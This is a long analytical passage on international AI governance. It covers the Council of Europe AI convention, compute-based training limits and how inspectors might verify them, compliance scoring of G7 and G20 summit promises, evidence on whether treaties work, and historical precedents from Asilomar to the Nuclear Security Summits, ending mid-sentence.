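The EU, acting alone, already ties AI rules to market access. In October 2026 it published the reference of the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The standard describes how a provider of high-risk AI should manage quality. Companies need not use it, but those that do can presume they meet the Act's requirement on quality management. The standard does not limit how capable a model may become.

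### The treaty that exists

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on the subject. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel helped to draft it, but China did not. According to the Council of Europe's own summary, states that join must ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, can challenge decisions that AI has shaped, and can complain to an authority. States must also assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

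The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other private companies, each state chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose direct application and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU will rely on its AI Act.

The convention does not cover national defence. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these activities must still comply with international law. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

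Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private activity and for national security to limit the convention's effect. "Exemption" is a little strong for the private sector, because states must address the risks there in some way. The research clause seems more important for the race between developers. A company training a frontier model for months before release is doing research on a system not yet available for use, so the convention would not apply to most of the race even if every state ratified it.

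Enforcement relies on reports. Each party must report within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must assign an independent national body to oversee compliance. A Conference of the Parties can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors. Parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, including all three from member states. Fifteen member states have signed, among them Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The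 convention takes effect three to four months after the fifth ratification, which would therefore have to arrive by the end of February 2027 for the treaty to be in force when leaders meet in Geneva that June.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, offers some reasons for the delay. Signing a treaty is often easier than getting it through ministries and parliament. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which would interpret the convention and gradually build expectations about how states should carry it out. The article applies the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law" to the convention, which has the form of binding law but for now mainly lets governments express support. A signatory is still legally bound not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

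### Counting the computation in a training run

A treaty aimed at the race itself needs a rule that outsiders can check. Most proposals limit the computation used in training, because computation requires chips, buildings and electricity. Such a rule might forbid training a model with more than 10^25 operations without approval. An operation (a floating-point operation, or FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication, and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

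*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements of this kind, four of which state a limit. Two require a licence for training above 10^25 floating-point operations and ban it above 10^27. Another bans it above 10^25. The strictest, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), bans training above 10^24 and requires monitoring from 10^22. The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest, so even people who want a limit disagree widely about where to set it.

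An inspector checks the rule by multiplying four quantities: the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and the number of seconds it runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, chips made by the American company Nvidia, reach 10^22 operations in about a week, which implies roughly 10^15 operations per second for each chip. If a real training run gets 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

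| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10^25 operations | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | A very large site, difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | Big cooling plant, visible from a satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 290 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

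The times follow from the assumptions above. The power figures and most of the descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten. Faster chips would shorten the times, so inspectors would have to convert every model of chip into H100-equivalents.

A developer willing to wait could evade the limit by running 1,000 chips for most of a year. To prevent this, two of the proposals also require a licence for any cluster above a certain speed, which one sets at 10^17 operations per second. That is the full speed of about 100 H100s, and a cluster running at that rate would need more than three years to reach 10^25 operations. The drawback is that inspectors would have to know about every container-sized cluster in the world.

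### What could stay hidden

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking the computation a party declares and searching for computation it does not. For a declared training run, the operator would report the code, data, chips and dates. Inspectors could re-run parts of the training on a computer that both sides trust and see whether the results match. They would then have to confirm that the data centre ran nothing else in the remaining time, for example by tapping the cables between chips or metering the power.

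These methods are not ready. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that power readings alone are weak evidence of how much computation ran if the operator is trying to cheat. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to produce evidence that a known cluster ran no undeclared work, but it does not address hidden clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a range of mechanisms and finds that governments could deploy some today, but these would do little for a treaty, and the ones a treaty needs most are mainly speculative or still in research.

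Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about verification. They describe six largely independent layers of checking, three technical and three that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying). The human layers need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal workforce. It will probably be possible to evade the technical layers until much more research is done. They also warn that verification could leak secrets and concentrate power, so they would confine checks to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

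Finding undeclared chips may be harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten use an inventory by the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but found the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the other 4.5 million could also be traced to an owner, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If each of those chips performs as well as an H100, one per cent of them could break the 10^25 rule in a month.

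Ten thousand chips in one place are still fairly easy to see. They fit into about 2,000 square metres but need cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. There are also few sites above 10 megawatts to check. A 2023 estimate put their number at between 335 and 1,325, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses draw about as much power as the smallest of these.

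That assumes nobody is hiding anything. If a state hid its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which is concerned with these dangers. They base the 10-megawatt limit on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may well do better than that study suggests.

Tracking new chips from the factory looks more promising than searching for buildings, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends it. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Each year without tracking adds to the number of chips they would have to search for.

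### A fixed threshold in a moving field

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

Suppose a model now takes 10,000 chips 29 days to train. If the computation required falls threefold each year, 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after about two years, and 100 chips could do so after about four. If it falls sixtyfold each year, these reductions take roughly seven and thirteen months. Satellites can find a site with 10,000 chips today, but a site with 1,000 looks like a supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. The legal limit also becomes less effective. After two years of threefold annual progress, a training run just below 10^25 operations would still need no approval, but it would produce a model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations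 to train today.

Governments could lower the threshold regularly, but that would cover more universities and ordinary businesses and require finding smaller sites. They could instead judge models by what they can do, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that capability tests must eventually supplement limits on computation. Such tests don't depend on how much computation was used, but a developer can't test a finished model until after training it.

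Barnett thinks this would often be too late. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. The files of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. He would therefore also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, perhaps with regular interviews of the leading researchers. He believes governments would need measures like these to hold AI development back for more than a few months. Such restrictions would be drastic and would affect a lot of research with no dangerous purpose. Barnett's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned of human extinction from AI, but his argument about erosion depends only on the rate of progress, and even at the lowest estimate a fixed threshold would be useful for just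 a few years.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Politicians have repeatedly cited nuclear arms control as a model. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that called, among many other things, for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation to cover technologies with global security implications (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*).

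The nuclear comparison works best for the supply of materials, because few facilities can enrich uranium and few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, also has practices worth copying. It supplements its inspections with cameras and other round-the-clock surveillance, and Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

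But physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the amount does not fall threefold every year, and nobody can copy plutonium onto a disk. Uranium enrichment is also specialised, whereas billions of people use AI. Ho and colleagues expected it to be hard to decide which systems need international control and which anybody should be free to use.

Inspection could also expose companies' secrets, because an inspector who sees how a company trains its best model could take the method back to their own country. For this reason Trager and colleagues would keep international staff out of the companies and leave oversight to national regulators. That should reassure the United States about its own laboratories, but it would also require the United States to trust a Chinese regulator whose government wants Chinese companies to win, and China would have to trust an American regulator in the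 same position. Technical checks that reveal only whether a company is complying would help both countries, which is one reason to fund the research now.

The record of other weapons treaties is mixed. Ho and colleagues note that negotiations over verification were fraught for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed for the Biological Weapons Convention. Biological research resembles AI more than uranium does, because the same laboratory can serve both medicine and weapons, and the dangerous product can be copied.

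Even a successful inspectorate could only report what it found. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, so neither country could expect the Council to punish it. The main deterrent would be the prospect that the other side would start racing again. As in the repeated game, that threat works only if cheating is detected quickly, and a hidden site with 10,000 chips could finish a training run in 29 days.

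## How to judge a summit, and how often summit promises are kept

To judge, some years later, whether a summit did any good, it helps to separate three levels of result. The output is what the meeting produces on paper, such as a declaration or a list of promises. The outcome is what governments and companies then do differently. The impact is the resulting change in risk.

Keeping an agreement does not guarantee that it achieves its purpose. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the International Whaling Convention, whose members kept fully to the quotas its commission set. The whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high.

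Meeting stated goals seems to help on average, though perhaps not by much. *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (Böhmelt, 2026) compared the performance of six international environmental organisations from 2008 to 2018 with fine-particle pollution in the countries where they worked. Pollution fell when the organisations did better, but moving from the worst performance to the best lowered the predicted level only from about 26.3 to 25.5, in a sample that ranged from 3.5 to 83.1. The study may miss other benefits, because fine particles are only one kind of environmental damage.

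### From a list of promises to a verdict

Judging a summit starts with listing what the participants promised. The researchers who track the G20, a group of large economies, count any "discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent" as a promise. Wu and Kaur (2025) used that definition in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* and found 174 promises in one declaration. They apply the definition generously, since one of the promises they scored begins "We recognize the need for".

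The next steps are to set a date, check each promise on that date, and ask what would have happened without the summit. Suppose ten governments each promise to open an AI testing laboratory within two years. After two years, six laboratories are open, three governments have passed a law or hired a director, and one has dropped the plan. Those results are the outcome, but showing an impact would require evidence that the laboratories caught dangerous flaws and that developers fixed them.

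Suppose four of the six governments had budgeted the money before the summit. Then the summit can have led to at most two of the open laboratories, unless those four budgeted early because they knew it was coming, as sometimes happens. Comparing the six with similar governments that did not attend, if there are any, would help.

### How the G7 and G20 scores work

The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, has graded how well G7 leaders' promises are kept every year since 1996, and a sister group does the same for the G20. For each promise, a member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The analysts convert the mean score, *S*, to a percentage using *P* = 50 × (*S* + 1).

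In the laboratory example, six governments get +1, three get 0 and one gets −1. The mean is (6 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.5, and the percentage is 50 × 1.5 = 75. This is higher than the share of governments that kept their word, which is six in ten. Ten governments that had all made a start but finished nothing would score 50 per cent.

The latest G7 figures come from the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), which covers the June 2025 summit in Canada. The table lists them beside Wu and Kaur's figures for the G20.

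| | G7, Kananaskis 2025 | G20, Rio de Janeiro 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Promises made | 148 | 174 |
| Promises scored | 20 | 13 |
| Average at the interim check | 75% | 64% |
| Final average | 80% | 70% |
| Highest member | European Union, 95% | Brazil and European Union, 92% |
| Lowest member | Japan, 65% | United States, 27% |
| Lowest promise | Roadmap for a critical minerals market, 31% | Humanitarian aid in Gaza and Lebanon, 48% |

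The G7's previous four summits scored between 90 and 96 per cent, so 80 is a clear drop, but it is still slightly above the long-run average of 78 given in *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 summit at Évian. Comparing years is risky because the analysts choose different promises each time.

The 80 per cent figure also looks less impressive when broken down. Eight members were each graded on twenty promises, giving 160 grades. Of these, 106 were full marks, 45 were partial and 9 were failures, so members fully kept their promises about two thirds of the time.

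Loose wording helps a government score well. Every G7 member got full marks for "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", which almost every government probably does in some form each year. The minerals roadmap was a specific document with a specific purpose, and no member got full marks for it. Five got 0 and three got −1, which the formula still converts into a score of 31 per cent.

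The choice of promises matters too. The G20 analysts prefer promises that they can measure and that members can at least partly carry out within a year. This is sensible for an annual report, but it leaves out promises whose value would show only after five or ten years. Wu and Kaur also warn that a score of −1 does not prove that a member was unwilling to act, since some policies take several years to carry out.

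One of the promises on AI at Kananaskis was to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small companies adopt it, and members scored 88 per cent for keeping it. Governments can keep a promise to sustain something by carrying on as before, so a high score is weak evidence that the summit changed anything. Anyone grading the promises that AI companies made at Seoul also has to check whether the companies were already doing what they promised.

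Future scores may be harder to establish. After the G20's Johannesburg summit of November 2025, the G20 Research Group (2025) noted that very few of the new promises required members to monitor and report on their progress, and it expected members to deliver little.

### Whether states keep only the easy promises

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) compares treaties to school concerts. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the orchestras, so she counts their mistakes. The orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, and she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

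So a compliance rate means little without what Downs and colleagues call depth, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them equally. Each gains from the deal but would gain more by cheating, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal as the cuts get deeper. The threat of a return to high tariffs for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. This is the same as the repeated racing game, except that the players can choose how much to promise.

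Cold War arms control fits the argument fairly well. The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited American and Soviet launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly as both sides were planning.

Downs and colleagues were arguing against a more hopeful view, set out by Chayes and Chayes three years earlier, that governments seldom break a treaty on purpose. On this view, some breaches happen because the text is unclear and each side reads it differently in good faith. Others happen because the state lacks the means to comply. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, which takes laws, technical staff and money. Some changes also take longer than the treaty allows.

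Chayes and Chayes also doubt that anybody can measure a general rate of compliance. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait, but for years it respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the invasions against that restraint. As for easy promises, they think a loose agreement may lead to more serious attention to a problem. That is a reasonable defence of a first summit, but a weaker defence of the fourth if the promises are still as loose.

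If Chayes and Chayes are right, most broken promises should result from poverty or unclear texts, and advice and money should fix the problem. The view of Downs and colleagues predicts instead that capable states will break clear promises when they benefit from doing so, and that more demanding agreements will need stronger penalties.

The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s supports Downs's view. It limited certain aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American ones weighed nearly 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth. Navies know how to weigh ships, so these excesses are hard to blame on unclear wording. Trade agreements also support Downs. Under the old rules, a country could veto a ruling against itself, but when governments agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation almost automatic.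 However, Chayes and Chayes are right that unclear texts can cause problems. The naval treaty never defined "naval base", and Japan's fortifications in the Pacific became one of the disputes.

Recent summit scores are difficult for both sides to explain. Lack of capacity cannot explain why the United States came last in the G20, or why G7 governments failed to finish a roadmap. Vague wording also seems to raise summit scores. But the American result may have less to do with the temptation to cheat than with an election, since a new government can choose which of its predecessor's summit promises to keep. Joe Biden's government made the Rio promises in November 2024, and Donald Trump was president for most of the period that the analysts checked.

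Whether states keep their AI promises depends heavily on what they promise. Clearer wording and technical help could do a lot for a country that wants to test models but has no staff to do it. A promise to slow frontier development would be deep in Downs's sense, and the states best able to break it are rich and capable. A good record of keeping easy promises is very weak evidence that they would keep that one.

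### What the statistics on treaties show

Researchers have done far more statistical work on treaties than on summits. Treaties are a useful upper bound for summits, because if binding law changes little, a declaration should not be expected to do more. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the lawyer Steven Hoffman says his team spent ten years studying whether treaties work. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects.

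*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled the 82 higher-quality studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. The paper found no measurable effect on average in the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime matters and security).

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help. Enforcement includes measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This matches the racing game, in which better detection deters nobody unless a penalty follows. The team had planned to examine enforcement in its protocol, *International law’s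 effects on health and its social determinants*, so the finding is less likely to be due to chance.

Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also appeared to do better. Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification, and no effect when they measured from its entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty change how governments behave, which would be encouraging for summits. A less favorable explanation is that governments may sign once they have already decided to change course.

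The method has weaknesses. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted every result into a z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty. A small effect in a large dataset can therefore look stronger than a large effect in a small dataset. A security treaty may also succeed by preventing wars, and wars that did not happen are difficult to count.

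Pooling studies cannot correct their faults either. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) tested whether membership of the world trade system appeared to affect things that have little or nothing to do with trade. They found a statistically significant effect on 34 per cent of them, when chance alone should produce about 5 per cent at the usual standard. Countries that join differ from those that stay out in ways the data do not record. The finding casts some doubt on the one field where Hoffman and colleagues saw consistent success.

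Researchers have argued longest about human rights treaties. Hoffman and colleagues linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign for the diplomatic credit. *Human rights treaties benefit the world's most oppressed* (Entman, 2019) describes a book in which the political scientist Emily Ritter argues that such treaties do work, and work best against the most repressive governments. In *Treaties and Human Rights*, Chilton and Posner (2018) suspect that apparent gains after ratification may only continue long-term trends.

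A treaty can still be useful if willing states are the first to sign it. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can both attract states that already intend to comply and hold them to it later if they waver. That seems right, and it applies to summit promises too. But the argument leaves open how much a treaty constrains states that waver, and the pooled studies give little reason to think the effect is large without penalties.

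### Reykjavik, and when to pass judgement

On 11 and 12 October 1986, the American president Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland. They discussed scrapping all ballistic missiles within ten years and even abolishing nuclear weapons. Gorbachev wanted to confine work on Reagan's planned missile shield to the laboratory, but Reagan refused, and they went home without an agreement. Many people called the meeting a failure.

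On 8 December 1987 the same two men signed the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 of them, and each had sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles. In 2019 the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating the treaty, and the treaty ended.

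Checking after one year, as the G7 analysts do, would have been two months too early, while checking in 1991 would have shown excellent results. Waiting longer also makes it harder to tell whether the summit caused the result, because every extra year adds other events that might explain it.

There is decent evidence that the Reykjavik summit mattered. Gorbachev stopped insisting that the deal count British and French nuclear forces, and the two leaders provisionally agreed to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. That agreement contained much of the later treaty. But Reagan had proposed eliminating such missiles in 1981, and Gorbachev brought the concession on British and French forces with him from Moscow, so the two days of talks did not produce it, though the date of the meeting may have pushed Soviet officials to prepare it. The deal then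 stalled until February 1987, when Gorbachev agreed to settle it separately from missile defence.

Downs and colleagues raise the harder problem that Soviet politics was changing, and that this change could have produced both the summit and the treaty. The treaty made deep cuts compared with what the Soviet Union had been doing. But they say that using this baseline is like measuring NATO's success by how Germany behaved after the Second World War compared with during it. Reykjavik probably sped up an agreement that Gorbachev's rise had made possible, but we can't know by how much.

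Historians can at least compare what each side would accept the week before a summit and the week after. For an AI summit, that means collecting budgets, draft laws and company plans beforehand, because people tend to remember their earlier intentions differently to fit what happened later.

### Five questions for any summit

1. Which sentences in the text could a government or company be caught breaking, and by what date? "We will publish our test results by March" is one. "We recognise the importance of safety" is not.
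2. What had each participant already announced, funded or begun before the summit was on the calendar?
3. Who will check, and can they see anything that the participants do not choose to publish?
4. What does a participant lose by breaking its promise, and would its next government or chief executive care?
5. If everybody keeps every promise, how much smaller is the danger?

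## What earlier summits achieved: gene technology, nuclear material and the ozone layer

Governments and scientists have met several times before to restrain a technology they only partly understood, and four of those efforts are old enough to judge. Molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, in 1975. National academies of science have held summits on human genome editing since 2015. Presidents and prime ministers met four times between 2010 and 2016 to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is strictly a treaty from a diplomatic conference, but its results are the best measured of the four. These examples probably make such meetings look more successful than they usually are, because people forget the ones that led nowhere.

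### Recombinant DNA: Asilomar, 1975

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a course at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was appalled. He contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop, because the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer gene through the population (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz dropped the experiment.

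Two years later John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to get animal genes working inside bacteria. They used recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Their work made the hazard seem much closer. It also made profits seem closer, since a bacterium carrying a human gene might produce drugs.

In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until the risks had been evaluated. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. The eleven signers included Berg, Baltimore, Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, so the request came from some of the people best placed to do the experiments. Researchers observed the pause for about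 seven months, until the conference in February 1975.

The organisers invited people who were doing or planning such work, along with some experts on hazards, and did not seek official government representatives. Their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* records 155 participants, 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. Working groups wrote proposals in advance, the committee drafted a statement at the end of the third day, and the participants amended it and voted by show of hands on the last day.

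They agreed that every experiment should have containment built into its design, and that the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Their published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sets out four levels of containment.

| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be tiny | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
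| Low | New organisms that should behave much like the old ones | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | A significant chance of disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, lower air pressure inside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Potentially severe harm to staff or the public | Air locks, a shower at every exit, treated air and waste, bacteria that tests show cannot spread |

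Some experiments, including work with toxin genes and with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, had to wait whatever the precautions. Using weakened bacteria was a clever precaution, because bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory are fairly harmless even if walls and air filters fail to contain them.

As *Trust in Science* explains, scientists could not learn how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them. Containment let the work go ahead while they found out. According to the statement, the rules would be strict at first and change with the evidence.

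In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines for the researchers it funded, who could lose their grants if they broke them. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared. Some towns went further and passed their own laws. *Asilomar Goes Underground* found that in the Boston area academics resented local regulation, while biotechnology firms and their investors welcomed it because it made their business more predictable. In Europe, a safety measure soon became part of a race with the United States. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, scientists who had been at the conference proposed a high-risk containment laboratory in Heidelberg and called it urgent if Europe wanted to keep up.

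### Who and what Asilomar left out

The conference was about accidents. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the American debate, which around 1970 had centered on the ethics of engineering human beings, moved in these years to the escape of dangerous microbes and who should regulate the research. Shortly before the meeting, a citizen from Wisconsin wrote to Berg asking about the moral and political questions, which the participants largely set aside.

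They also said little about weapons. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and would have understood that danger better than most of those present. By coincidence, the Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union went on to run a vast secret weapons programme despite having ratified it.

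Commercial interests were the other omission. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause and three months before the conference, and Yi reports that Berg knew of the plan. Cohen and Boyer, who developed the techniques, had both signed the letter, and Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene, and Yi sees little evidence that anybody effectively regulated the technology in these commercial races. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies that took no federal money, although many followed them voluntarily.

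This is why historians dispute Asilomar as a model. *Taking responsibility* (2025), an article in Science, says the meeting's legacy lies much more in the idea that scientists can govern themselves and keep the public's trust than in any specific rule. Critics have long objected that a small group of experts chose which risks counted and then settled only those. Alexander Capron, who attended, told WBHM that the participants were mostly excited about the work (*50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*). He remembers them queuing at a payphone to tell colleagues about the latest advances.

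Asilomar did well on the question the scientists chose, which was how to do the experiments safely. Only a few laboratories had the skill to do them, most depended on public grants, and waiting delayed their work by months without losing them a market. But the hazards were milder than Pollack had feared, so the containment rules were never tested against the kind of organism they were meant for.

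### Human genome editing: 2015, 2018 and 2023

By 2015 a new tool, CRISPR, had made it cheap and fairly easy to change a chosen gene in a living cell. Scientists feared that somebody would use it on an embryo. Such an edit, called a "germline" edit, is heritable, so a mistake could pass to the child's descendants. The same method might also one day be used to select desirable traits.

The American, British and Chinese academies of science called a summit in Washington in December 2015. Its organising committee included Berg and David Baltimore, who had both organised Asilomar. In its statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing*, the committee said that laboratory research should proceed under appropriate oversight. It said that using edited embryos to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social consensus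 that the particular use was appropriate. The committee judged that no proposed use met these conditions, according to a passage quoted in Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities*, but it wanted regular reviews. The heads of the academies promised to keep leading a global discussion, according to the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015).

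The statement gave nobody the job of checking whether clinics followed it. In November 2018, just before the second summit, in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) referred back to the 2015 position, and the organisers condemned He's work as irresponsible. They also suggested it was time to define a rigorous path towards clinical trials, which some people read as a step back from the earlier caution.

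Most of the legal change came afterwards, from states. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and since March 2021 China's criminal law has covered implanting edited embryos. The World Health Organization convened an expert committee, which in 2021 recommended a global registry of research and ways to report suspect work. The organisers of the third summit, in London in March 2023, said that heritable editing was still unacceptable, and much of that meeting was about making gene therapies for existing patients safer and affordable. The organisers publish their views after each summit, but the series has never led to a treaty or an inspectorate.

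The 2015 statement did some good, although the first clear violation came within three years. It gave other scientists an agreed standard by which to condemn He within days, and very few people seem to have followed him. It may have deterred others, though nobody can know how many. But the academies had no power over a researcher with private ambitions and access to a fertility clinic, and their 2018 summit gave He a date and an audience for his announcement.

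### The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016

A terrorist group probably could not enrich uranium, but it might steal uranium that was already enriched. Highly enriched uranium (HEU), which can fuel a bomb, was kept at research reactors and laboratories in dozens of countries, and some of these sites had poor locks and few guards. Separated plutonium posed the same danger. President Barack Obama proposed a summit on the problem in 2009 and held it in Washington in April 2010. Forty-seven national delegations came, 38 of them led by a head of state or government, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. Summits followed in Seoul in 2012 and The Hague in 2014, and the last was in Washington in 2016.

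Each nuclear security summit produced a conventional communiqué, but the useful invention was the "house gift", a specific promise that a leader brought from home, such as closing a reactor or giving up a stock of uranium. When the full summit could not agree, groups of countries could also make joint promises, known as "gift baskets". One from 2014 committed its members to better implement international guidance on nuclear security. China, India and Jordan joined it later, bringing the total to 38 members (White House, 2016).

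Ukraine's house gift, for example, was a 2010 promise to give up four bombs' worth of HEU. The last of it left the country in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. In 2016 Japan sent away more than 500 kilograms of HEU and plutonium. The White House (2016) fact sheet on the summits reports that, over the whole period, countries removed or diluted material from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries. *About NSS* (Nuclear Security Summit 2016) reports that operators also shut down 24 research reactors and isotope plants in 15 countries or converted them to low-enriched uranium, which is useless for a bomb, and that countries installed radiation detectors at 328 border crossings, ports and airports.

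The totals depend on who was counting:

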